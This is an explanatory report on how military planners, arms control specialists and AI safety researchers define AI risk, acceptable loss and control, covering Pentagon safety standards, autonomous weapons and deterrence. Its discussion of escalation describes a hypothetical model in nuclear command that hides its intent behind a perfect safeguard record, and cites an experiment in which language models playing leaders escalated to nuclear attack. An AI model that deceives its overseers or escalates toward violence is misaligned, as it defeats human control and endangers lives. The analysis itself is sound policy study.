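# How militaries, arms control specialists and AI safety researchers define AI risk, and why they talk past each other

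## The three groups and where they meet

Military planners, arms control specialists and AI safety researchers would all accept the statement "AI must be kept under human control". A commander would take it to mean that weapons and software act only on orders from the chain of command, and that an identifiable officer answers for what they do. A treaty negotiator would take it to mean that a person understands and decides on each use of force, in every army that signs the treaty. An AI safety researcher would take it to mean that people can correct or stop an AI system even if it pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

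All three readings have some standing in policy or research. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, prefers the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", which its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states in November to preserve. Days later, nations at a UN meeting agreed to further talks but made no firm commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The safety researcher's reading appears in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, which lists "loss of control" among the technical failures that could contribute to a catastrophe. The commander and the negotiator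 are both concerned with the use of force, while the safety researcher's worry could arise with a system that has nothing to do with weapons.

### Who they are

Military planners plan operations, or buy, test and field weapons. They come from the officer corps, engineering and the civil service, and work for defence ministries and the armed services. They organise against losing, which includes failed missions, units killed because their equipment broke, and weapons fired without authority. They therefore see a weapon that doesn't work as a danger in itself, and the Department of Defense wants an autonomous weapon to have shown its reliability and effectiveness "under realistic conditions".

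Arms control specialists try to limit weapons or the danger of war between states. Many are lawyers, diplomats or political scientists, and some are physicists. They work for foreign ministries, UN bodies, think tanks and national laboratories. One camp grew out of the nuclear standoff and fears a war that neither side wanted. Another works from humanitarian law and fears weapons that kill civilians, or that kill without anyone being accountable. These camps can disagree sharply. For example, the first may see a nuclear arsenal as the reason nobody attacks, while the second may see it as a stock of indiscriminate weapons.

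AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm through misuse, accident or escape from human control. Most trained in computer science or mathematics, and a few in philosophy. They work at AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The field formed around concern about a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop.

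System safety engineers are a fourth group. Their field is older than AI safety, and they already work in defence. In aviation, nuclear power and weapons, they identify a system's hazards and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the field's risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. The Pentagon's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882.

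Khlaaf and Myers West belong to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They complain that AI safety researchers borrowed the engineers' vocabulary and changed its meaning. One of their examples is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can notice and repel an intruder. In AI it now means probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards. They argue that an engineer would call this stress-testing and would first ask where the model will operate and what it could damage there. The engineers have the same employer as the planners and share a vocabulary with the safety researchers, so they are well placed to notice when a word's meaning changes.

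Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, increasingly bring the three groups into contact. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes defence contractors forming partnerships with AI companies to put such models into military tools. It also discusses JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services. JADC2 relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to bring in the command and communications systems for nuclear weapons. A military planner can reasonably see this as a way to make faster decisions. An arms control specialist may see the risk of a crisis in which a rival government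 can't tell whether a move was deliberate, and a safety researcher may see a model of uncertain reliability close to nuclear forces.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control, because arms control specialists have no tool for inspecting AI models. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows how an AI model will behave in a crisis.

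### The basic concepts

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is, so a decades-old missile that homes in on radar signals can qualify. There is no agreed international definition. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) count even mines as autonomous weapons, since a mine strikes with no human input at the time, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

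A decision-support system gives advice but leaves the action to a person. A much-discussed example is Lavender, which the Israeli military uses. Reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts describe it as a database that scores people by their phone records, social media connections and changes of address, then ranks them as possible targets. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel says a human operator must approve every strike.

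The line between the two categories is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and directs drones should count as a weapon in its own right once it can do so without an operator. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that AI is not itself a weapon, only a support or automation function. The two positions are closer than they sound, because CSIS is describing software that orders strikes, while Khlaaf and Myers West are objecting to comparisons between AI in general and the atomic bomb. The official definition may change too, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and to review it every year.

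Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. This is narrower than safety as the engineers understand it. A guided missile that hits the building its operator chose has done what its user intended, even if that building is a hospital.

Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that attacking would do it more harm than good, because the attack would fail or the retaliation would be unbearable. It is hard to study because when it works, no attack happens. Arms control rests on the related idea that war is not a zero-sum game, so even enemies can both gain by giving up weapons that make a first strike tempting. Fujimoto and Benz take this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Arms control has a long history but is currently weak. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

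Confidence-building measures require less than arms control. Rivals keep their weapons but make their conduct easier to predict, for instance by announcing exercises in advance so that nobody mistakes one for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they see these measures as a tool that is available sooner.

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, Track II talks are between private experts who cannot commit their governments, and Track 1.5 talks include both. American and Chinese specialists have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they decided that each side needed to write its own glossary so that the other could understand what it meant.

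### What "AI" refers to

Those glossaries start from a problem that affects every group here. Wood and colleagues, most of them at Hamburg University of Technology, argue that "military AI" covers so many kinds of machine that most general statements about it are wrong. They sort the machines loosely by use, and the table lists the main types with examples and some of the concerns they raise about each.

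| Type | What it does | Examples | Typical worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence processing | Turns images, intercepts and sensor data into reports | MetaConstellation, Clearview AI, Primer | False matches, skewed data |
| Target nomination | Ranks people or places as possible targets | Lavender, Gospel | People hand over the decision on who may die |
| "Last mile" autonomy | Completes an attack that people set up, or takes over when jamming cuts the link | Cheongeom anti-tank missile, TAF Drones module | Unreliable or mistaken targeting |
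| Full mission autonomy | Plans and carries out an attack from a broad goal | Ghost Bat, Kizilelma (in development) | Overloaded commanders, pressure to cut people out for speed |
| Swarms | Coordinates many drones at once | In development | Behaviour that people can't follow |
| Maintenance | Predicts which parts will fail | US Air Force's PANDA | Blind spots where a crash destroyed the data |
| War-gaming | Searches for new strategies | Gamebreaker, GhostPlay | Plans that nobody can explain |
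| Office work | Searches regulations, drafts text | GAMECHANGER, Ask Sage | Invented or subtly altered wording |

Their central claim is that criticisms of one type of system often don't apply to another. Clearview AI identifies faces, so errors that fall unevenly on ethnic groups are a serious concern. Primer transcribes and summarises intercepted speech, where a person's looks hardly matter, but a poorly trained system could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Lavender and a last-mile missile differ even more. Lavender produces a ranked list of names, and officers may be tempted to let it make a grave moral choice for them. With the missile, people have already set the parameters of the attack, and the main concern is whether it hits the right target.

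Reliability is a narrower worry, but still a significant one. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that kills crews. The calculation is only suggestive, because the variety of the images matters more than their running time, and engineers probably chose them with care, as Wood and colleagues acknowledge.

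A safety researcher could fairly reply that if the same language model sits inside a targeting tool, a war game and an email assistant, a flaw in the model may turn up in all three, so it makes sense to study the flaw once. Wood and colleagues do accept that some features of development and training matter across several kinds of AI, and that a system of one type may contain a language model. They also accept that law and governance sometimes need "AI" as an umbrella term. But they advise dropping the term when discussing a particular system or use, and instead stating how the system was designed or trained, what it can do, which step of the work it performs, and what control people have over it.

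Applying the advice to the phrase at the start of this section shows that the speakers may be talking about different systems. The negotiator might mean image-recognition software that steers a drone through the last seconds of an attack, after a person has chosen the area. The safety researcher might mean a frontier model that writes software on its own for hours while company staff watch its output. Each could be right about their own system without having addressed the other's.

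### Three possible explanations

The groups may still disagree even after specifying the machine they are discussing. Three explanations for the disagreement are worth testing, and more than one could be true.

The groups may use the same words differently. CNAS complains that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably. It defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable, and an existential event as one that irreversibly ends civilisation or humanity. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, which adds to the confusion. Some safety researchers expect such problems. In *Would it be good or bad for the US military*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor favoured more engagement with national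 security officials but granted that ideas about AI risk could get distorted in the process. If vocabulary is the main obstacle, careful definitions should bring people visibly closer.

The three groups may have different aims, in which case better definitions would clarify their disagreement but not resolve it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes an order to ensure that no company or other body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A commander would call that control, but a safety researcher who wants a model's maker to be free to withdraw a faulty version at once could fully understand the order and still object to it.

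The groups may also expect different things of AI. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a model in a nuclear command system that shows its operators a perfect safeguard record while it works towards recommending a first strike. Wood and colleagues warn against attributing agency to such machines, and Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risk from AI speculative. People who disagree about whether a machine could deceive its operators will disagree about which precautions are worth taking, even if they define their terms the same way and all want to avoid the same war. In that case, evidence about how the systems behave would do more to bring them together than shared definitions.

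## How military planners define risk, acceptable loss and control

Military planners assume that every choice, including waiting, can get people killed. If an army withholds a drone defence until engineers have fixed every fault, its soldiers face enemy drones without it. American troops in Iraq drove Humvees that roadside bombs could tear open, and the Pentagon did not buy mine-resistant vehicles in large numbers until 2007. Accident records do not include the casualties from that delay, because the Humvees had not malfunctioned.

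Pentagon officials now reason this way about drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who promised that the country's counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), gives officials until October 2027 to bring a new headquarters for drones and robots into initial operation. Its mission is to build them rapidly and cheaply while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. The mission statement doesn't mention reliability, though frequent drone failures would also make the cost exchange a losing one.

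The case for fielding a new system quickly is strongest when the threat is close and the system works. A faulty defence leaves soldiers as exposed as before and may make them less careful. Planners therefore need some way to decide how much malfunction they will accept.

### From a hazard to a signature

The Department of Defense defines risk and related terms narrowly in *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness or damage. Risk is the severity of the mishap combined with its probability. Acceptable risk is whatever the designated authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition sets no numerical limit, so what counts as acceptable depends on who decides.

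Engineers first look for hazards, using accident data, experience with similar systems and the way people will use the machine, and log each one. They then choose a severity category:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
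- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything smaller.

One death is thus enough for an outcome to count as "catastrophic", whereas the CNAS primer uses the word only for events that initially overwhelm a state. An engineer and a safety researcher could both warn of catastrophic risk while thinking of outcomes that differ in scale by a factor of thousands.

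Under the dollar thresholds, the loss of a $50,000 drone in a crash that hurts nobody is Negligible, and even constant losses of that kind rate only Medium. The loss of a crewed aircraft costing $10 million or more falls into the top category even if the pilot is unhurt. Planners can therefore tolerate a crash rate in disposable drones that would ground a fighter.

Engineers next assign a probability, which should be based on measured rates where they have them. An appendix gives numerical bands as a non-mandatory example. The project team must also choose what to count, such as missile firings, flight hours or the life of one item. The matrix then converts severity and probability into a risk level.

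| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

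A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. No amount of training or warning can earn it.

Engineers must try to lower the risk before anyone accepts it, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so. The first choice is a design that removes the hazard. The second is a design change that makes a mishap less likely or less severe, followed by safety devices, then warnings to the crew, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on that last group alone.

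An official must accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the top acquisition executive of the service concerned or of the whole department decides whether to accept High risks. Officials at the level of a program executive officer decide on Serious risks, and the manager of the individual programme decides on Medium and Low risks. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

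The Pentagon considers this step essential. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that in 2022 a working group looked for an outside standard to replace MIL-STD-882E and identified 31 candidates. Only one seemed viable, and the group rejected it too, partly because it had no mandatory matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to known hazards.

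### One AI hazard in the matrix

An army might buy one of the "last mile" drones described in the previous section, whose image-recognition software finishes the attack if jamming cuts the link. One hazard is that the software mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one. Someone would probably die, so the severity is Catastrophic.

If this error happened once in 2,000 realistic test firings, its probability would be classed as Remote and the risk as Serious. A program executive officer could accept that risk if the users agreed. Four errors in 2,000 firings would raise the probability to Occasional and the risk to High, and the decision would go to the acquisition executive.

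The test leaves the error rate uncertain. If the true rate were about 1 in 420, the army would still see one error or none in 2,000 firings about 5% of the time. The evidence is compatible with both Serious and High, so chance in the test programme may determine who signs. Showing that the risk is Medium would take far more testing. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in a million, the army would need about three million firings without an error.

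The bands are also wide. The Remote band covers a thousandfold range, so over 10,000 firings a Remote hazard could kill friendly troops about ten times or almost certainly not at all, and it would be labelled Serious in either case.

### Harm on purpose, and harm left unopposed

The matrix leaves out the people the drone will kill when it works. In *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), Braun, Brettin and colleagues try to include those deaths in a single framework. Drawing on their experience with automated driving, the engineers, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, distinguish three kinds of risk in a defence system: unintended harm that the system causes, intended harm to an attacker, and harm from a threat that nobody stops.

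Their example is a ground-based air defence system protecting a city. Its missile may miss and hit the ground, or launch without a command. Debris will fall even after a perfect interception. Any harm from these events is unintended, and engineers should reduce it as they would for a car or a factory. Destroying the attacking aircraft is intended harm. The deaths the aircraft would cause if it got through are the harm from the threat.

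Civilian safety engineering assumes that less risk is better, and it defines harm broadly enough to include destroying a target aircraft and killing its crew. Applied literally, this rule would require engineers to make a missile less dangerous to its target. Braun and colleagues therefore exclude intended harm from safety engineering and leave it to military decisions and the law of armed conflict. Planners still have reasons to limit intended harm, but these come from the purpose of the attack and the law, not from a general preference for less risk.

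Counting the harm from the threat gives planners their strongest argument for deploying a defensive system, because it shows what would happen without one. Suppose an undefended attack kills four people on average, the system stops 80% of attacks, and debris kills 0.1 people per attack. Deployment then saves 3.1 lives per attack. If storage accidents and stray launches kill 0.03 people on average over the deployment, the system saves lives overall when planners expect more than about one attack in every hundred deployments.

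If the system had a safety lock that cut accident deaths to 0.01 but slowed the launch, it would stop only 70% of attacks and save 2.7 lives per attack. The locked version would be the better choice only if planners expected fewer than one attack in every twenty deployments, as in peacetime. In a war, the lock would lead to more deaths. Braun and colleagues note that development can take decades, so the engineers who choose the lock may not know whether the system will be used in peacetime or war.

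The result depends on the expected number of attacks, which is the figure planners know least about. Braun and colleagues call such risks "extremely hard to calculate", since they depend on what other governments will do. Deployment can also change the number. A visible defence may deter an attacker, but the launcher may become a target, or a rival may respond with more missiles. A planner who treats the threat as fixed can use this calculation to justify almost any weapon.

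The balance also doesn't show who is harmed. Braun and colleagues argue that it is fair to weigh harm from debris against lives saved, because both arise in the same attack. But the people hit by debris may live in a different district from those the interception saved, and neither group chose where the launcher stands.

### Acceptable loss in operations

Once a weapon reaches the troops, commanders become responsible for weighing its risks. They usually distinguish risk to mission, the chance of failing to achieve the objective, from risk to force, the chance of losing their own people and equipment. Lowering one often raises the other. Moving a convoy only after dark, for example, protects the drivers but may deliver the ammunition too late. For commanders, acceptable loss is the harm they will tolerate for a particular objective, so a loss that is acceptable for holding a bridge can be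 unacceptable for a patrol.

Drones change the trade-off between risk to force and risk to mission. If a robot clears a minefield, risk to force falls sharply, but risk to mission may rise because an enemy can jam the robot. A less capable machine may also put nearby civilians in more danger than a trained soldier would, and neither term includes that danger.

The law of war forbids commanders to aim at civilians. Its rule of proportionality also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. A strike likely to kill two civilians might be lawful against a launcher about to fire on a city and unlawful against a single sentry. The rule sets no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, and lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or should have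 known at the time rather than by how many people died.

Engineers and lawyers can classify the same death differently. Braun and colleagues count collateral damage as unintended harm, to be reduced like any other. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counted collateral damage as part of an "unintended engagement" only at "unacceptable levels", meaning beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Under that definition, a weapon that kills two bystanders within those limits has not failed.

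A 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E brought the two views a little closer. The amended standard, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the current edition and includes civilian harm from military operations among the things engineers should consider. Hales lists the features the Pentagon had in mind, including the ability to abort a weapon after launch and to adjust the size of its explosion. Such features can spare bystanders while leaving the weapon dangerous to its target. The changes Hales lists do not alter the risk matrix.

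### Control as command authority

Military planners' idea of control starts from command and control, which means a commander's authority over forces and the means of directing them. A commander gives soldiers orders, sets limits and holds people to account afterwards, without directing their every action. Planners treat an autonomous weapon in much the same way. The human decision may come before launch, when someone chooses the type of target, the area and the time limit.

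Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may switch on a defence system that fires automatically, because nobody could approve each shot in time. A strike in a town leaves more time and calls for more judgement.

People remain responsible in either case. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

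Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, but it is unclear how much this review restrains anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a news site, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either none had met the conditions or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell congressional committees about a waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

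The Department of Defense website still carries the January 2023 version of the directive, although the 90 days that President Trump's June memorandum allowed for an update ended on 3 September 2026. Another order, from earlier in 2026, requires the Pentagon's AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order's wording implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The order does not change the directive's text, but it moves decisions about limits on the models' use from the company to the chain of command.

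Some senators want to write the human role into law. A bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress. The bill doesn't define that judgement, so commanders would still have to interpret "appropriate".

### Where the matrix struggles

The drone example works only if 2,000 firings on a test range reveal something about war, and that assumption is weak for AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", the often rapid decline in a model's performance outside the conditions it was trained on. Its example is a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep tuning the weapon until it passes the European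 tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. The operators might not notice, because it is hard to inspect how the model reaches its decisions.

An enemy makes this worse by looking for whatever confuses the drone's software, a problem that does not arise with metal fatigue. Once the enemy finds a paint pattern or decoy that works, an error rate of 1 in 2,000 could become 1 in 2 within a week, because the earlier rate applied only under the test conditions.

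The matrix also rates each hazard separately, so splitting a hazard into parts can lower its rating. A hazard that has a probability of 1 in 200 and could kill someone is rated High. If engineers log it as ten hazards, one for each cause and each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, they have ten Serious risks, none of which has to go to the acquisition executive, though the danger to the troops is the same. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers ordinarily divide problems into parts.

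The risk matrix also doesn't show the danger of many weapons failing together because they share software. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking friendly troops. If the failures are independent, the army should expect about one, and the chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 10 million. If the failures all come from one flaw in the shared model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every drone fails at once. Each drone has the same place in the matrix in both cases. Safety researchers can catch the difference because they tend to study the model itself, across all its uses.

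The best reply from weapons testers to these objections is in the standard itself. The standard, issued in 2012, acknowledges that the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. For software, engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has. The drone attacks with nobody able to intervene, so it falls into the most autonomous category. Because it could also kill someone, it requires the strictest checks: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the team skips any of these, it must record the risk as High. Missing evidence therefore counts against the weapon, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

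An optional appendix rates software defects by counting safeguards. A defect is High risk if it can lead directly to a death or if no independent safeguard remains to prevent one, and the risk falls as the number of remaining safeguards rises. The drone's misidentification is High by this test, whereas the firing-range figure made it Serious. The safeguard count is the better guide here because an enemy's new decoy would not change it.

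This approach also has a gap. Reading the code of an image-recognition program reveals little about its mistakes, because its behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on testing, but a brittle program can pass its tests and still fail in conditions they didn't cover. The classification can also make a system look safer than it is. An engineer might give a target-list tool like Lavender a lower category because officers check each name, but that check is barely a safeguard if the officers approve names in seconds.

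Testers can also point out that acceptance isn't final. If accident reports or user feedback show that a risk is higher than engineers thought, an official must accept it again at its new level. This works well for faults that appear gradually, but less well for a shared flaw that appears in a thousand drones on the first day of a war.

For hazards that add up or interact, MIL-STD-882E includes separate analyses of the whole system and of several systems working together. Engineers can also deliberately cause failures in testing to see how the equipment responds. The standard's analyses are optional tasks, which a contractor must perform only if the contract names them. The Department of Defense also has a safety guide for unmanned systems, written for engineers, programme managers and test managers.

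## How arms control specialists define risk, acceptable loss and control

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the classic aims of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wanted potential enemies to cooperate in making war less likely, less destructive if it happened, and cheaper to prepare for. A missile that never misfires can still make war more likely if it convinces a rival that the rival's own missiles would not survive the start of a war.

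Arms control specialists look for risk in the relations between states. A missile could pass every check in the Pentagon's safety standard without anyone asking how a rival government would see it.

The three aims can also conflict. A country that cuts its arsenal to ten missiles in one field saves money and could do less damage in a war, but an enemy could destroy all ten in a single strike and might be tempted to try. Many specialists would prefer both sides to keep more missiles, hidden at sea.

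### The danger of a weapon that works

Strategic stability means that no state has a rational incentive to attack first. In the Cold War it depended on second-strike forces, nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Software that could locate missile submarines by combining sonar, satellite images and radio intercepts would undermine stability even if it made no mistakes. Whether AI can do this reliably is disputed, but a government that suspects a rival has such software may put its forces on higher alert.

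A government may also attack because it expects to be attacked. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 units of whatever it values in a war it starts, and 100 in a war its rival starts. If it puts the chance of an imminent attack at *p*, it loses 100*p* on average by waiting and 60 by attacking, so attacking looks better only when *p* is above 60%. Better targeting software might let it destroy more of the rival's missiles on the ground and cut its expected loss from attacking first to 20. Attacking would then look better once *p* passed 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to attack first itself.

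Second-strike forces reduce the incentive to attack first. If both sides' weapons would survive any attack, starting a war is nearly as bad for a country as being attacked first, and neither side gains by attacking even when it is almost sure that the other will.

Faster targeting makes states more afraid of losing their missiles in an attack. If software can match a satellite image of a mobile launcher to an available missile in minutes instead of the hours a human staff needed, the launcher's crew may no longer have time to move. A military planner would call that an improvement, but an arms control specialist would ask how the other side will make up for the lost time, for example by letting junior officers launch without asking the capital.

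In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An officer with less time or a more convincing system might have passed the warning on.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses a line without intending to, or without knowing the line was there. A targeting program might correctly identify an enemy radar, but its users might not know that the radar also warns the enemy of nuclear attack. The strike would succeed, and the enemy might read it as the first step of a nuclear war.

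A simple error can also end mutual restraint. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) recall that Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

Governments usually defuse such incidents by explaining them. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that this would work after an AI failure, because the government may be unable to say why its system attacked or promise a rival that it won't attack again. They also cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national leaders with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions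 were more common. A simulation can't show what a model would do in a real command post, but it gives specialists a reason to test for escalation as well as malfunction.

### Acceptable loss as the enemy counts it

Deterrence theory focuses on the loss an enemy would find unacceptable. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify that loss. He said the United States needed "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still inflict that much damage on the attacker.

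In February 1965, McNamara's statement to the House Armed Services Committee put the level of destruction needed to deter the Soviet Union at a quarter to a third of its population and about two-thirds of its industrial capacity. By his last annual statement to Congress, in January 1968, the level had fallen to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of the industry. The change must have come from Washington, because Soviet society hadn't become more fragile in those three years.

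A table in the 1968 statement helps to explain the choice. If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 74 million people, or 30% of the population, and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to 39% of the population but the industrial damage only to 77%. The threshold was partly a way to decide when to stop buying missiles, and Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, later acknowledged that these diminishing returns had influenced it.

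McNamara's threshold was also a guess about how much loss would deter Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and kept fighting. The prospect of losing Moscow alone might have deterred its leaders, or they might have accepted far worse in a desperate crisis. Engineers can revise an accident rate after each test, but nobody could test McNamara's threshold without a nuclear war.

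"Acceptable loss" has opposite meanings for militaries and arms control specialists. A military official who signs for a residual risk accepts possible harm to people on their own side, under rules that specify who may sign. McNamara was estimating how much harm an enemy would refuse to accept, and the enemy had no part in setting the figure.

The theory also requires a government to leave its own citizens exposed to attack. If each side is safe only while the other can retaliate, a shield over one country's cities is dangerous because its government might think it could attack and survive. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended. The air defence calculation in the previous section, which counted lives saved per attack, would favour almost any shield that worked. An arms control specialist would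 also count the chance that the shield provokes an attack or a costly build-up.

Specialists in humanitarian law hold that some harms are unacceptable whatever the military gain, such as those from a bullet that leaves glass splinters in the body where X-rays can't find them. Lamberth and Scharre's term "perceived horribleness" covers a weapon's cruelty, its indiscriminate effects and its power to upset a stable balance. Governments weigh this horribleness against military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones but also more useful, and global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons.

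### Control as restraint that rivals can check

Commanders exercise control through a chain of command. States don't take orders from their rivals, so arms control specialists use the word more loosely, to mean restraint that states agree on and can check. Lamberth and Scharre include limits on research, production, deployment and use, and note that some restraint has worked without any written agreement. They find that an agreement's legal status has made little difference. States mostly comply because they fear that others will copy any violation.

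Their history of past limits suggests what makes restraint last.

| Limit | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas fired in projectiles (before 1914) | Failed | Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the text allowed |
| Rules that submarines must surface and warn merchant ships | Failed | Obeying them exposed submarines to lightly armed merchant ships |
| Restraint on bombing cities, 1939–40 | Collapsed | One navigation error set off retaliation |
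| Chemical weapons ban | Mostly held | Simple, complete rule and modest military value |
| Blinding laser ban | Held | It covers the weapon's purpose, so new technology doesn't outdate it |
| US–Soviet missile treaties | Held for years, and some later collapsed | Only two parties, and limits on building in peacetime |

Lamberth and Scharre also listed the bans on landmines and cluster munitions among the successes. Since then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawal weakens the claim that complete bans last but fits the broader argument, because landmines became more valuable to those countries after Russia invaded Ukraine. The withdrawals set a discouraging precedent for AI, which many governments already expect to determine who wins wars.

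Checking compliance is easier for missiles than for software. Satellites can photograph silos, and the New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Lamberth and Scharre consider several ways round this:

- **Inspecting the software.** A government could change the code after the inspectors left. Devices that watched for changes continuously could catch this, but an innocent update on the eve of a crisis might set off an alarm.
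- **Limiting the hardware.** States worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not.
- **Regulating behaviour.** Navies could agree how uncrewed ships must act near other vessels, whatever algorithm steers them. Nobody could observe AI's role in nuclear command this way.
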